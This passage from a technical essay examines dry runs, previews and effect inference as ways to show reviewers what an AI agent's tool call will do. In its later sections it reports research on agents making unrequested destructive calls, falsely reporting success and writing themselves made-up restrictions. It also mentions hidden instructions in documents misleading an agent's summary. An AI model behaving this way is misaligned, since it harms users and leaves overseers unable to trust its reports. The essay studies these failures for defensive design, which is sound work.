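Tool labels are the same for every call, so they can't show that customer C-204 has 1,200 files. A preview can, because the server that prepares it has the stored data and account settings. To request a preview, which programmers call a dry run, the client adds an argument to the proposed call, and the server checks or simulates the call without carrying it out. Providers use the term for anything from a permission check to a full list of changes, so a reviewer needs to know what a particular dry run covers before relying on it.

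### Four kinds of preview

| Kind | Example | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | `DryRun` in AWS's EC2 | The caller may make this call | Everything the call would do |
| Validity check | Google's `validate_only` | The server would accept the call as things stand | Any effect that the normal response omits |
| Cost estimate | BigQuery's dry run | The query is valid and would read about this much data | The price for this account |
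| Simulated result | Terraform plans, CloudFormation change sets | Which resources would appear, change or disappear | Whether every step will work, and effects elsewhere |

EC2 is AWS's service for renting servers. This shortened request asks whether the caller could terminate one, which means deleting it for good:

```
Action=TerminateInstances&InstanceId.1=i-0a12&DryRun=true
```

According to AWS's *Query Requests*, EC2 returns `DryRunOperation` if the caller has the required permissions and `UnauthorizedOperation` otherwise. The response is the same for an idle test server and for the only server running a shop's website. The check is more useful for finding keys with too many permissions. If an agent that only writes reports gets `DryRunOperation` here, somebody should restrict its key.

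AWS's encryption service, KMS, uses the same argument name for a check that also covers the call's other arguments. AWS's *testing permissions* explains that a KMS dry run always fails with a message that gives the reason. Even a call that would have worked returns `DryRunOperationException`, which an agent could mistake for a real error.

The `validate_only` argument comes from Google's *Change validation*, part of the company's guidance for API designers. A server that supports it runs all the checks it would run on a live request and returns the response that request would have produced, except for details such as an identifier it hasn't generated yet. But deleting C-204 gets the same response in the test account and the live one, so an accurate preview would look the same in both. Some previews return even less. In Google's advertising API, `validate_only` returns only errors.

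BigQuery's dry run estimates how much data a query would read. For the ten-row query on a 20-tebibyte table, it would report about 22 trillion bytes, which the host would have to convert into a price of $125. For a statement that deletes rows, the dry run also estimates the data processed, not how many rows would be deleted.

A simulated result is usually the most informative preview. Customers of AWS's CloudFormation describe the servers, databases and permissions they want in a file called a template, and CloudFormation works out what to change. HashiCorp's Terraform does the same for many providers, and its `terraform plan` command previews the changes without making them. CloudFormation's equivalent is a change set, which lists the resources CloudFormation would add, modify or delete, with their properties before and after.

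A CloudFormation change set, which previews an update, can show that the update would replace a database. CloudFormation can't alter some settings of an existing database, so when someone edits one of them, it creates a new database and deletes the old one. The edit may look like a small correction, but the change set lists a replacement.

AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a change set doesn't guarantee a successful update. CloudFormation checks for common problems, such as conflicting names, but others can still make the update fail. Before deleting a storage bucket, for instance, it checks whether the bucket contains files but not whether a policy forbids the deletion, according to AWS's *validate stack deployments*. An update could therefore stop partway through changes that a reviewer had approved as a whole.

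### Plans based on outdated settings

A simulation can also start from the wrong data. AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* gives an example about the memory of a small program:

| | Memory |
|---|---|
| Original template | 128 MB |
| Live program, after an engineer's emergency fix | 512 MB |
| New template, by a developer unaware of the fix | 256 MB |

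A standard change set compares only the two templates, so it shows memory increasing from 128 to 256 MB. The update would actually halve the memory and might bring back the outage that the engineer had fixed. Even a careful reviewer would find no sign of this in the change set.

In November, AWS (2025) introduced "drift-aware" change sets, which also read the live settings and would show the drop from 512 to 256 MB. For the 27 resource types listed in AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, and for passwords and other secrets, CloudFormation still compares only the templates. The change set marks whether each "before" value comes from the live resource or from the last deployment, so a reviewer can see which values may be out of date.

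Applying a drift-aware change set has a broader effect than applying a standard one because CloudFormation changes every drifted resource to match the template, including resources the developer didn't edit. It may detach a permission somebody attached through a separate template. The preview lists these changes, but a reviewer who looks only for the expected edit could miss them.

### How Kubernetes keeps a dry run harmless

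Kubernetes at first offered only a local dry run. Its command-line tool checked the request on the user's own computer and never contacted the server. As Kubernetes (2019) explained, this missed the server's own checks, the defaults it would fill in and any changes that other programs would make to the request. The server-side version, which became stable in 2020, sends the request through almost all of the normal process:

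1. The server checks that the caller has permission to make the real request.
2. It runs the request past admission controllers, which can reject it or change it. Some are built in. Others, called admission webhooks, are separate programs that the server contacts over HTTP.
3. It fills in missing fields and checks that the resulting object is valid.
4. It would normally store the object, but in a dry run it skips this step.
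5. It returns the object it would have stored.

Skipping step 4 isn't enough to make a dry run harmless, because an admission controller may change other data while checking a request. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design proposal for dry runs, gives the example of the controller that enforces quotas, which also updates the amount remaining. Suppose a team may run 20 Pods, already has 19 and previews the creation of one more. If the controller counted the preview, the team would appear to have used its whole quota, and the real request might fail.

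The built-in controllers all support dry runs, but anyone can write a webhook. Each webhook therefore has to declare one of two values in a field named `sideEffects`:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `None` | Calling the webhook has no side effects |
| `NoneOnDryRun` | The webhook may have side effects, but suppresses them when the server marks a request as a dry run |

If a relevant webhook has declared neither, the server doesn't contact it and rejects the whole dry run, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*.

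This can block harmless previews. In *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a post on the forum of Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, a user reported that a webhook "does not support dry run". The webhook's name suggests that it only validated settings, but its side effects were listed as "Unknown", so the server could not determine that it was safe. A reply suggested that a different installation method would set the right value.

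A server that meets such a component during a preview can run it and risk a real effect, leave it out and produce an incomplete preview, or refuse the request. Kubernetes refuses when the component is a webhook. An accurate preview of deleting C-204 would similarly require every part of the invented provider's system to handle dry runs. The billing module, for example, would have to recognise the dry run, work out that it would cancel a subscription and report this without cancelling anything. It would also have to pass the dry-run mark on to any system it called. If one module ignored the mark, the preview could cancel the subscription.

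Kubernetes guarantees that dry runs have no side effects, but for webhooks this depends on truthful declarations, much as MCP's labels do. A webhook mistakenly declared as `None` can still cause a side effect during a preview. If a webhook has no declaration, a Kubernetes server always refuses the dry run, while MCP lets each host decide what to do about an unlabelled tool.

A harmless preview may still be incomplete. Controllers, the background programs that act on stored objects, don't respond to a dry run because nothing has been stored. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, from the documentation for Knative, a system that runs web services on Kubernetes, notes that a dry run doesn't start Pods or contact external systems. A dry run of deleting a Deployment with 20 Pods won't list the Pods, because the garbage collector, which is a controller, would delete them later. Kubernetes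 runs the preview without these controllers instead of refusing the dry run.

Dry runs also require the same permissions as real requests, so an administrator can't give an agent a Kubernetes key that lets it preview deletions but not make them. The host could instead keep the key that allows deletions, run the preview itself and show the result to the agent and the reviewer.

### A preview that turns out to be real

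Small mistakes can turn a dry run into a live call. Here are two requests to create a Pod:

```
POST /api/v1/namespaces/test/pods?dryRun=All    → creates nothing
POST /api/v1/namespaces/test/pods?dryRun        → creates the Pod
```

Kubernetes' *API Overview* explains that side effects are allowed if `dryRun` has no value. A reviewer who saw `dryRun` in such a request would probably assume it was safe.

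A developer made a similar mistake with Google's advertising API. In *How to initialize a Google Ads Client Service*, Maia (2021) described setting `validate_only` to true on the client, the object that sends a program's requests, but the calls still changed live data. Google's reference page lists `validate_only` as a field of each request, so setting it on the client presumably had no effect, and the program gave no warning.

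The same thing can happen with a provider that doesn't support dry runs. Many servers ignore arguments they don't recognise, so an agent that sends `DELETE /v1/customers/C-204?dry_run=true` on a guess might delete the customer. A host can reduce this risk by adding the argument itself, and only to calls for which the provider documents it. Testing the dry run on a disposable record first also takes little effort.

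### When the data changes after approval

Even a perfect simulation describes only the state at the moment it ran. If a preview at 9:00 shows that a folder is empty and a colleague saves a contract there at 9:20, approving the folder's deletion at 9:30 also deletes the contract. In the earlier notation, where *x* stands for everything except the request, the reviewer approves F(*r*, *x₁*) and the server carries out F(*r*, *x₂*). BigQuery's dry-run message begins its estimate with the condition "Assuming the tables are not modified".

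One remedy is to save the plan and approve that exact plan. Without a saved plan, `terraform apply` makes a new one and normally prompts for approval. With a saved plan, it carries out the listed operations without prompting. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that passing the file counts as approval. A reviewer who approves a saved plan to delete one server can therefore be confident that applying it won't delete two.

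Terraform also checks whether a saved plan is out of date. It keeps a record of the resources it manages and increases the record's serial number with every new version. A reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, on HashiCorp's forum, explains that the plan file includes this number and that Terraform compares it with the latest one before applying the plan. If somebody has applied another plan in the meantime, the numbers differ and Terraform rejects the saved plan.

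The serial number tracks Terraform's own record. If a colleague edits a server through the provider's website, the record stays the same and the old plan still passes the check. HashiCorp recommends preventing changes outside Terraform if a team applies plans without human approval.

A version number on the object itself catches such edits. Kubernetes gives every stored object a `resourceVersion`. A client can include the version it last read in an update, and the server returns a conflict error if the object has changed since. HTTP has a standard header for the same purpose, so the invented provider could accept this:

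```
DELETE /v1/customers/C-204
If-Match: "version-17"
```

If C-204 is now at version 18, the server rejects the deletion and the reviewer has to look again. This check catches only changes that update the version number. If the number tracks only the customer's record, adding a file to the customer's folder leaves it at 17, and the deletion removes a file the reviewer never saw. To prevent that, the provider would need one version number covering the customer and all its dependents.

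Such a broad version number might change too often to be useful. Suppose changes to C-204's data arrive at random, six an hour on average, and a reviewer takes 20 minutes to decide. The chance that the version is still current is

**e^(−6 × 1/3) = e^(−2) ≈ 14%**

The other 86% of approvals would expire before anyone could use them, mostly because of changes that didn't matter. The Kubernetes documentation describes a similar problem with busy objects, where edits to unrelated fields can block an update. Kubernetes also supports narrower conditions, which allow a change only if chosen values are still as expected. The approval for C-204 could require that the customer still has no active subscription and no more than the three files the reviewer saw. But someone would have to choose the right conditions, and a condition on files wouldn't catch a new workspace member.

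### Effects outside the provider's systems

A saved plan or version number can't cover systems that the provider doesn't control. A preview of the change to deal D-31 could include the invoice and the van only if the accounting system and the delivery firm both supported dry runs and accepted the dry-run mark from the service before them. Companies that already exchange webhooks could agree to do this, but each would have to build it, and a preview would leave out any effects that one of them failed to report.

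A dry run cannot show how people will react, such as whether Ana will forward her calendar invitation to a journalist. A reviewer has to judge that from experience.

### What cryptocurrency wallets show about previews

Users of cryptocurrency have had to approve opaque requests for years, with no provider that could reverse a mistake. A wallet is a program or device that holds a secret key and uses it to sign transactions. Many transactions are calls to a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain. The wallet may receive the call in this form, shortened here:

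```
0x095ea7b3 000000…5f3c ffffff…ffff
```

On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, a call can be a string whose first part names a function that lets someone else spend the owner's tokens, whose second part is the spender's address, and whose third part allows an effectively unlimited amount. For a long time, many wallets showed users little more than a string like this, and people in the industry call approving it "blind signing".

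Developers responded partly with standards that make signing requests easier to read. EIP-712, proposed in 2017, lets a wallet show named fields such as "spender" and "amount" for some kinds of signed message. ERC-7730, proposed in 2024, adds files that describe how to present a contract's calls in ordinary words. Even with these standards, the request leaves out whatever depends on stored data.

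Transaction simulation supplies some of that. The wallet, or a service it uses, runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state and shows which balances would change. Blockchains suit this unusually well because their code and data are public, so a contract can be simulated together with all the other contracts it calls. Few business APIs offer anything similar. Even on a blockchain, the state can change between the simulation and the real transaction, and thieves have built contracts that look harmless when simulated but take the user's money when run for real.

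In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the web interface that prepared a transaction several people had to sign. The signers' screens showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed handed over control of the wallet, and their signing devices didn't display it in a way that made this obvious.

Requiring several signatures gave little protection because all the signers relied on the same false display. A separate simulation of the data they were signing could have helped. A simulation that listed only balance changes might not have been enough, because the transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet and the money left afterwards, though an attentive signer might have noticed that the expected transfer was missing from the list.

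A host that asks for approval of an agent's call faces a similar risk if the prompt shows the agent's own summary. The agent could describe the deletion of C-204 as "removing a duplicate record", either by mistake or because of hidden instructions in a document it read. The host should build the preview from the exact call it is about to send and ask for new approval if any argument changes.

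## How can effects be worked out when nobody has declared them?

Many providers offer no dry run, and many tools have missing or wrong labels. To learn what such a tool does, someone can run it somewhere safe and look at what changed, read its code, or study its documentation together with records of earlier calls. Researchers tried all three methods in 2026, mostly on simulated services or on tools whose code was public.

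### Running a function and comparing the data

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used test of how well language models call tools. Its multi-turn part simulates eight services, including a file system, a messaging service, a travel agency and a trading account, with 128 functions in all. The function descriptions cover arguments and return values, but none mentions that a call deletes, sends or pays. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) worked out the missing effects by experiment.

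For `rm`, which deletes a file, the procedure goes roughly like this (the file names are invented):

1. Start the simulated file system with a folder that contains `notes.txt` and `plan.txt`, and save a snapshot of its data.
2. Call `rm` on `notes.txt` and save a second snapshot.
3. Compare the two. `notes.txt` has gone, so `rm` is a write. A function is a read if no successful call changes anything.
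4. Call `rm` on `notes.txt` again. The call fails and the data stay the same, which is evidence that `rm` is idempotent.
5. Record what changed, in this case the folder's contents. This is the function's footprint.
6. Repeat the test from other starting states.

With *s* again for the stored data and *r(s)* for the data after the call, the two rules are

**write: r(s) ≠ s for at least one tested s**

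**idempotent: r(r(s)) = r(s) for every tested s**

A single example is enough to prove that a function writes, but a sample can only support the conclusion that it is idempotent, because idempotence must hold in every possible state.

The researchers tested each function from up to 40 starting states and stopped after 20 successful calls. They also used 5,188 recorded conversations, most of them from language models, whose mistakes led to situations that a tidy test would have missed. They found 79 reads and 49 writes, 16 of which were not idempotent. Some results are hard to guess from the names. For example, copying a file is not idempotent, but reposting a message is, because the second attempt fails. The reads include `cd`, which changes the current folder. It changes no files, but a later `rm` may then delete a file in the wrong place.

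### When is a change destructive?

Snapshots can show that a file is gone, but somebody has to judge whether the loss matters. Kovalenko and Redchych call a write destructive if it erases or replaces data, affects somebody else, transfers money or has a physical effect, such as braking a car. This definition is broader than MCP's `destructiveHint`. Their previous paper, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), explains that sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the sender's mailbox has only gained a message.

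Four annotators labelled the functions separately: the two authors and two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. They agreed unanimously on 38 of the 49 writes. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 if the annotators always agree, was 0.75 for the writes. That is fairly high, but on three functions both humans disagreed with both models:

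| Function | Humans | Models | Point of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| `echo`, when it overwrites a file | Not destructive | Destructive | Whether replacing a file's contents deletes them |
| `rmdir`, on an empty folder | Destructive | Not destructive | Whether removing an empty folder deletes anything that matters |
| `create_ticket` | Not destructive | Destructive | Whether filing a ticket reaches the support staff |

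The models' answer for `echo` seems right, since a file's overwritten contents may be as hard to recover as a deleted file. Their answer for `rmdir` is also defensible, because one call can recreate an empty folder. The answer for `create_ticket` depends on whether anyone reads the tickets, which we can't determine from a simulator without support staff.

One author alone marked six more functions as destructive, including pressing and releasing a car's brake pedal. Releasing the brake is harmless if the car is parked on level ground but could kill somebody if it is on a hill, so a single label can't be right in both situations.

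Each annotator judged between 16 and 21 functions destructive. The researchers cautiously counted every function that at least one annotator had marked, which gave 24. This choice hardly affected how models ranked in later tests, but it greatly changed the number of violations. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls according to one annotator's list and 201 according to the final list. A company that tells its host to stop "destructive" calls would face the same choice, and a broad definition could nearly triple the interruptions.

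### Do models use the labels?

BFCL normally checks the data and results at the end of each turn against a reference solution, so an unnecessary call doesn't lower the score if everything still matches. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed recorded runs and also marked a conversation as failed if it included a destructive call that wasn't in the reference or repeated a non-idempotent write. On the 200 conversations in the base category, the score of the leading open model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%, below Claude Sonnet 5.5, which fell only from 71.5% to 69.0%.

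Models made unrequested destructive calls especially often when the benchmark withheld a function the task needed. They often used a destructive function in place of the missing one instead of reporting the problem.

The researchers then added the inferred effects to every description as MCP-style labels, with no instruction to use them. Average accuracy changed by at most 1.9 points for any of the eight models tested, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five.

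Seven of the eight models were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. A larger model, or one told to check the labels, might make better use of them. The result also doesn't apply to hosts, which can block every call labelled destructive whether or not the model uses the label.

Training small models on labelled tools has helped only a little. In their previous paper, Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small model to use office tools and tested it on 547 tasks in an online shop it had never seen. The original model made only 7 payments, cancellations or refunds without the required confirmation. The trained model made 24, and a version whose training included effect labels made 19. Training had made the model much better at completing tasks but less likely to ask for confirmation.

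In BFCL, a model that stops to ask a question normally fails the turn because nobody answers. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a scripted user who did answer, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average, mostly by asking for clarification. Models hardly ever asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than 6 in which it got a "yes" from the user before every such call. The user had already requested these actions, so a model that went ahead wasn't necessarily careless. But a host that wants confirmation before each deletion can't expect the model to ask for it on its own.

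### What an experiment can miss

An experiment can detect only changes in the data that the tester records. In BFCL, `contact_customer_support` changes no data, and `place_order` doesn't reduce the account's balance. Contacting a person would therefore look like a read, and placing an order would look free, to a tester who had only the snapshots. The human and model annotators were there partly to catch such cases.

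A more realistic copy of a service can have the same gap. For *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built replicas of Slack, Google Calendar and two other closed services from public documentation. They compare every table before and after a task, and an agent fails if anything changed that the task doesn't explain. The replicas leave out notifications because the agent can't observe them and they don't affect its score. That is reasonable for grading agents, but a reviewer who tested the "Redundancy consultation" on such a replica would see one new event and no sign of the emails to Ana and Ben.

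The tester also has to hit on the right conditions. Suppose a side effect occurs in one out of every 20 possible starting states. The chance that 20 calls from independently chosen states all miss it is

**0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%**

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked the simulated tools in four benchmarks against their descriptions. They tested their checker by planting faults in the tools' code, and traced 33 faults that it missed. For 29 of these, a rule covered the fault, but no test call made the tool behave differently. Some of those faults may have been harmless.

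A test can uncover a charge when it creates the right conditions. According to one telecom tool's description, a phone line must be active before a customer can buy more data. But a test request for a suspended line succeeded, adding 40 gigabytes and a draft bill for $80. The researchers already knew of this bug from reading the code, so the test only confirmed it.

Comparing the data is also more reliable than trusting a tool's response. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a benchmark based on medical records in which the agent receives a message that its request "executed successfully" even though the software never changes a record.

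### Reading the tool's code

Reading a tool's code can reveal effects that no test triggered. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. (This is a different group from the Shi and colleagues who counted tool annotations.) Their program collected the code behind each tool and had a language model compare it with the tool's description. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.9%. In about 470 of these, roughly a quarter, the main problem was an undeclared side effect.

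One tool was described as converting a "local" PDF file, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as asking the user before submitting an order to an exchange, but it submitted the order without asking.

The researchers checked 400 results by hand. Of 200 flagged tools, 8 were consistent with their descriptions, and of 200 unflagged tools, 5 were inconsistent. If that 2.5% error rate holds for all of the about 15,100 unflagged tools, the program probably missed around 380 inconsistent ones.

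A host can also use code analysis to stop unwanted effects. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, present a system from Brown University that does this. Their example is a tool called `write_file`, whose description says that it writes content to a file. Its code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. The system works in four steps:

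1. An analyser follows the code from the tool's starting point and lists every kind of effect it could have. For `write_file`, these are writing a file and sending data over the network.
2. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox, which checks the details while the tool is running.
3. The analyser verifies that every effect has a sandbox and that no code can change the sandbox's settings.
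4. The host compares the list with the user's policy. It either refuses the call or sends it with limits, such as permission to write only in the project's folder.

The sandbox is necessary because the code doesn't determine which file the tool will write. The path is passed in the call, and it could point to a harmless test file or to the settings that run whenever the user opens a command line. If the host relied on the analysis alone, it would have to refuse both.

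The researchers tried a prototype on three scenarios, each with a wanted and an unwanted version. In one, an agent publishes a project that either does or doesn't contain a secret key. The prototype allowed all three wanted versions and blocked all three unwanted ones, while a single sandbox around the whole server blocked one wanted version and one unwanted version. Six cases on one server are only a demonstration, and the researchers supplied the right policy each time. The prototype works for tools written in Rust, but many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably.

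### Learning from documents and earlier calls

In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models write a short "contract" for each tool, listing what must be true before a call, what the call produces and how risky it is. The models worked from the tool's documentation and from records of earlier calls, which show the task's state before and after each call. The records can fill gaps in the documentation, which might state that a calendar search returns a list of events but not that it also supplies the identifier needed to change an event.

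The researchers used the contracts to choose which tool an agent should see next. With contracts based on documentation alone, the agent would have seen the correct tool in 84.1% of 283 steps. Adding the records raised this to 100%. That score is less impressive because the records came mainly from correct runs of the benchmark's tasks, and the test also followed correct runs. In addition, the 100 tools were invented and the calls were simulated.

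Such contracts would be less useful to a reviewer. They can contain only terms from a fixed list, so if the list has no term for emailing a customer, the contract can't include that effect, however strong the evidence. The researchers wanted to find the effects that make the next step possible, and an agent rarely needs an unexpected email or charge to continue. The models were also poor at judging risk from documentation, labeling it correctly for 67% of tools on average.

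### A live account with closed code

Suppose a reviewer wants to know what will happen if an agent deletes C-204 at the invented provider. The provider's code is secret. The agent uses an MCP server from another company, which publishes its code. These are some of the effects in the live account, and whether each method would show them:

| Effect | Experiment in a test account | Analysis of the MCP server's code | Documents and earlier calls |
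|---|---|---|---|
| The provider deletes 1,200 files | Yes, if the test customer has files, but not how many C-204 has | No | Yes, if the manual mentions it or the records include files |
| The provider emails four colleagues | Only if the tester checks their inboxes | No | Only if the manual mentions it or somebody recorded the emails |
| The accounting system receives a webhook | Only if the test account has the same webhook | No | Only if the records include webhooks from this account |
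| The MCP server reports the call to its own metrics service | No | Yes | Probably not |

Code analysis is the only method that would reliably catch the last effect, but it would miss the other three. It could show that the tool sends a DELETE request to the provider, but not what the provider does next. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot cover web APIs and databases. Their prototype can restrict which internet domains a tool contacts, but looking up a customer and deleting one would both use the provider's domain. If the MCP server runs on someone else's machine, the user also needs proof that it is running the code the analyser checked. The researchers propose using special hardware to provide this proof.

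Testing in the live account would be dangerous because each test would delete real data. It would also be unreliable, since colleagues could change the data between the before and after snapshots, and the provider's API might not return everything the provider stores. A test account avoids the danger but may have different settings. If only the live account has a webhook to the accounting system, deletions in the test account won't trigger it.

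Records of earlier deletions in the live account would come closest to showing what a new deletion will do, because they reflect the account's real settings. But Babu and Iyer warn that real records may be sparse and may leave out rare behaviour. The business may never have deleted a customer with so many files, and an administrator could have added a webhook since the last deletion.

These methods are better at finding general rules than at predicting the effects of a particular call. An experiment with one customer and three files is enough to show that deleting a customer also deletes files. A host given this rule can look up C-204 in the live account and count its 1,200 files before forwarding the call.

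## Does the AI agent that proposes a call know what it will do?

An approval prompt may include a plain-language summary, such as "Deletes a duplicate customer record. Nothing else will change." If the agent wrote it, the reviewer can't tell from the wording whether the second sentence is based on a careful search of the account or a guess. The agent has the same endpoint and manual as the reviewer, and may never have looked at C-204's subscription, files or webhooks. At PocketOS, the agent guessed that a deletion would affect only staging.

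An agent may recognise that deleting customers is risky but be unable to predict that deleting customer C-204 will cancel a subscription and lock out four colleagues. It may also be able to do both and still send the call without checking or asking. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, with very different results.

### Recognising a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from the same 328 cases in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. They used ToolEmu (2024), which introduced simulating an agent's tools with a language model. The model reads each call and writes a plausible response, so nobody has to build a working bank or file system. In one case, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and an agent deletes files without checking whether they are important.

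| Test | What the model had to do | Pass rates of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether a short, general description of the action was risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | Say whether the detailed record of the agent's run was risky | 60–88% |
| Execution | Continue the task from just before the risky step, safely | 5–26% |

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "risky" would have had a perfect score on the knowledge and identification tests. The cases also came from runs in which an agent had already done something dangerous, which makes them harder than ordinary work. Passing the execution test required the top safety score from a model acting as judge.

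Safety instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test from 18% to 55%. When a second copy of the same model criticised each action the agent proposed, the rate was 80%. The critic had no extra training, so the agent evidently wasn't using much of what the model could recognise. Kovalenko and Redchych saw a similar problem when effect labels hardly changed what models did.

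The models Tang and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer models are much better at checking before they act. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". In most runs, two records fitted the description, and they varied how much of this ambiguity the search tool revealed. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

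| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search reported a count of two, the newest models opened the second record every time and then did not go ahead. When a user asked them to delete a folder and wrongly added "It is empty", they also never deleted it if the tool showed one item inside. Earlier agents that normally followed such requests deleted the folder in 28% of runs.

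But the newest models almost always acted when the search gave no sign of a second record. An agent can't respond to a difference that its lookups don't show, as with the two accounts that each held a C-204, so it could only ask every time. A stricter instruction to the earlier agents reduced cancellations about equally whether one or two records matched.

In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, the lookup tool returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, even the two newest models tested changed the wrong account in about one in five conversations. Some tools in MCP servers and similar toolkits also limit how many results they return, and about two in five of these gave no sign that more existed. Nearly all of those limits were ten or more, so two customers with the same name would usually both appear, but a list of 1,200 files would be cut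 short.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that all 19 open models tested on ToolEmu usually acted at the first opportunity, even when they could have gathered information first. Extra safety training made the models safer but less helpful. Looking things up and then offering the user clear options usually scored well on both safety and helpfulness, but training didn't lead the models to do this.

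### Predicting what will change

In their ServiceNow environment, Gupta and colleagues asked models to predict every change that a series of calls would make to the database. The models had descriptions of the tables and tools, along with some examples. Their score was

**overlap = correct predictions / all changes that were predicted or occurred**

If a call makes 88 changes and a model predicts 22 of them and nothing else, the overlap is 22/88 = 25%. GPT-5.1 averaged 18% overlap, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. The models predicted the complete set of changes correctly only 5–9% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly predicted too few changes. A typical omission was the update to a separate table of performance measurements when an incident is created. All three models did better on user accounts, where the overlap exceeded 50%, than on knowledge articles.

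A prediction counted as correct only if the table, column, old value and new value all matched exactly, so writing "0" instead of "false" was an error. A reviewer would be satisfied with "this cancels a subscription", which is much easier to predict. The models also hadn't seen the starting data. Newer models would probably score higher, but they still couldn't know the old values without seeing that data.

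When Sonnet 4.5 could see a log of the database changes after each call, it completed 30% of tasks without breaking a rule, up from 4%. The log comes too late to prevent the first mistake, but an agent can use it to notice that a workflow has lowered someone's clearance before the agent assigns more equipment.

Other researchers train language models to predict how an environment will respond. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that do this for MCP tool calls, among other things. An agent could use one to simulate a call without affecting the account. However, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that a response may show only part of what changed, and that deleting a file can produce no informative output. For C-204, a perfect model would predict a 204 response in both the test account and the live one.

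Agents may also use predictions badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents generally did worse when told to consult a predictive model before acting than when consulting it was optional.

### When a guess becomes a statement

An agent can be very useful for preparing a summary because it can read the provider's page on deletion, list C-204's files and look up a cancellation fee much faster than a person can. But it can also write a confident summary without doing any of this.

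*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tested ten models on a simulated system of 86 functions with realistic flaws, such as adverts in search results, missing units and cryptic errors. When one kind of flaw was introduced at a time, the models' average accuracy in making the right calls fell from 62% to 55%. Irrelevant content reduced accuracy the most, from 60% to 47%. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to turn devices on in over 30% of cases, even though the documentation clearly said to make sure that a light was on before changing its colour.

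In one conversation, a user asked an agent to text the last person who had messaged them. The tool would not return the full message history, but its response showed that recent messages were available. The agent texted John Hill, the first person in the user's contacts, instead of requesting fewer messages, and reported the message as "delivered successfully". The researchers count this as a false report of success, in which the agent distorted the user's request to claim it had finished.

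Some models often report success falsely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) checked agents' claims of finishing a task against the actual state of the system, and found rates of false success from 13% to 89%, depending on the model. In one benchmark, the rate was 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44–52% where none could. A summary written before a call is harder to verify because there is no result to compare it with.

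As an agent works, it can start treating a guess as a fact. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) traced 64 unsupported restrictions in notes that agents wrote for later stages of a task. In 46 of these cases, the agent's earlier reasoning had already connected the action with approval, often tentatively, as in "I might need approval". Unsupported restrictions make an agent too cautious, but the same process could make it not cautious enough if "this is probably a test account" became "this is a test account".

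A summary is easier to check if every claimed effect has its own evidence:

| Claim about deleting C-204 | Evidence shown with it |
|---|---|
| It will delete 1,200 files | A complete count from the live account, with the query and the time |
| It will cancel one subscription | The provider's page on deletion, and a lookup showing that the subscription is active |
| It may email four colleagues | None: the agent could not read the notification settings |

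The host should attach the original query results, or run the queries again, because an agent can misquote a number or invent a source. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026), a server similarly verifies an agent's claims about an action instead of trusting its explanation. Even a genuine result can mislead, since a lookup that returns only the first match might show one subscription when C-204 has two.

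An agent can't confirm the claim "nothing else will change" with a single query, because none covers every system that might react to the call. An honest agent could instead list what it checked and what it couldn't check.

### Models as reviewers

A host can also give the proposed call to a separate model, which allows or blocks it. The coding agent Claude Code does this in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a dangerous call, or the tools' outputs, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

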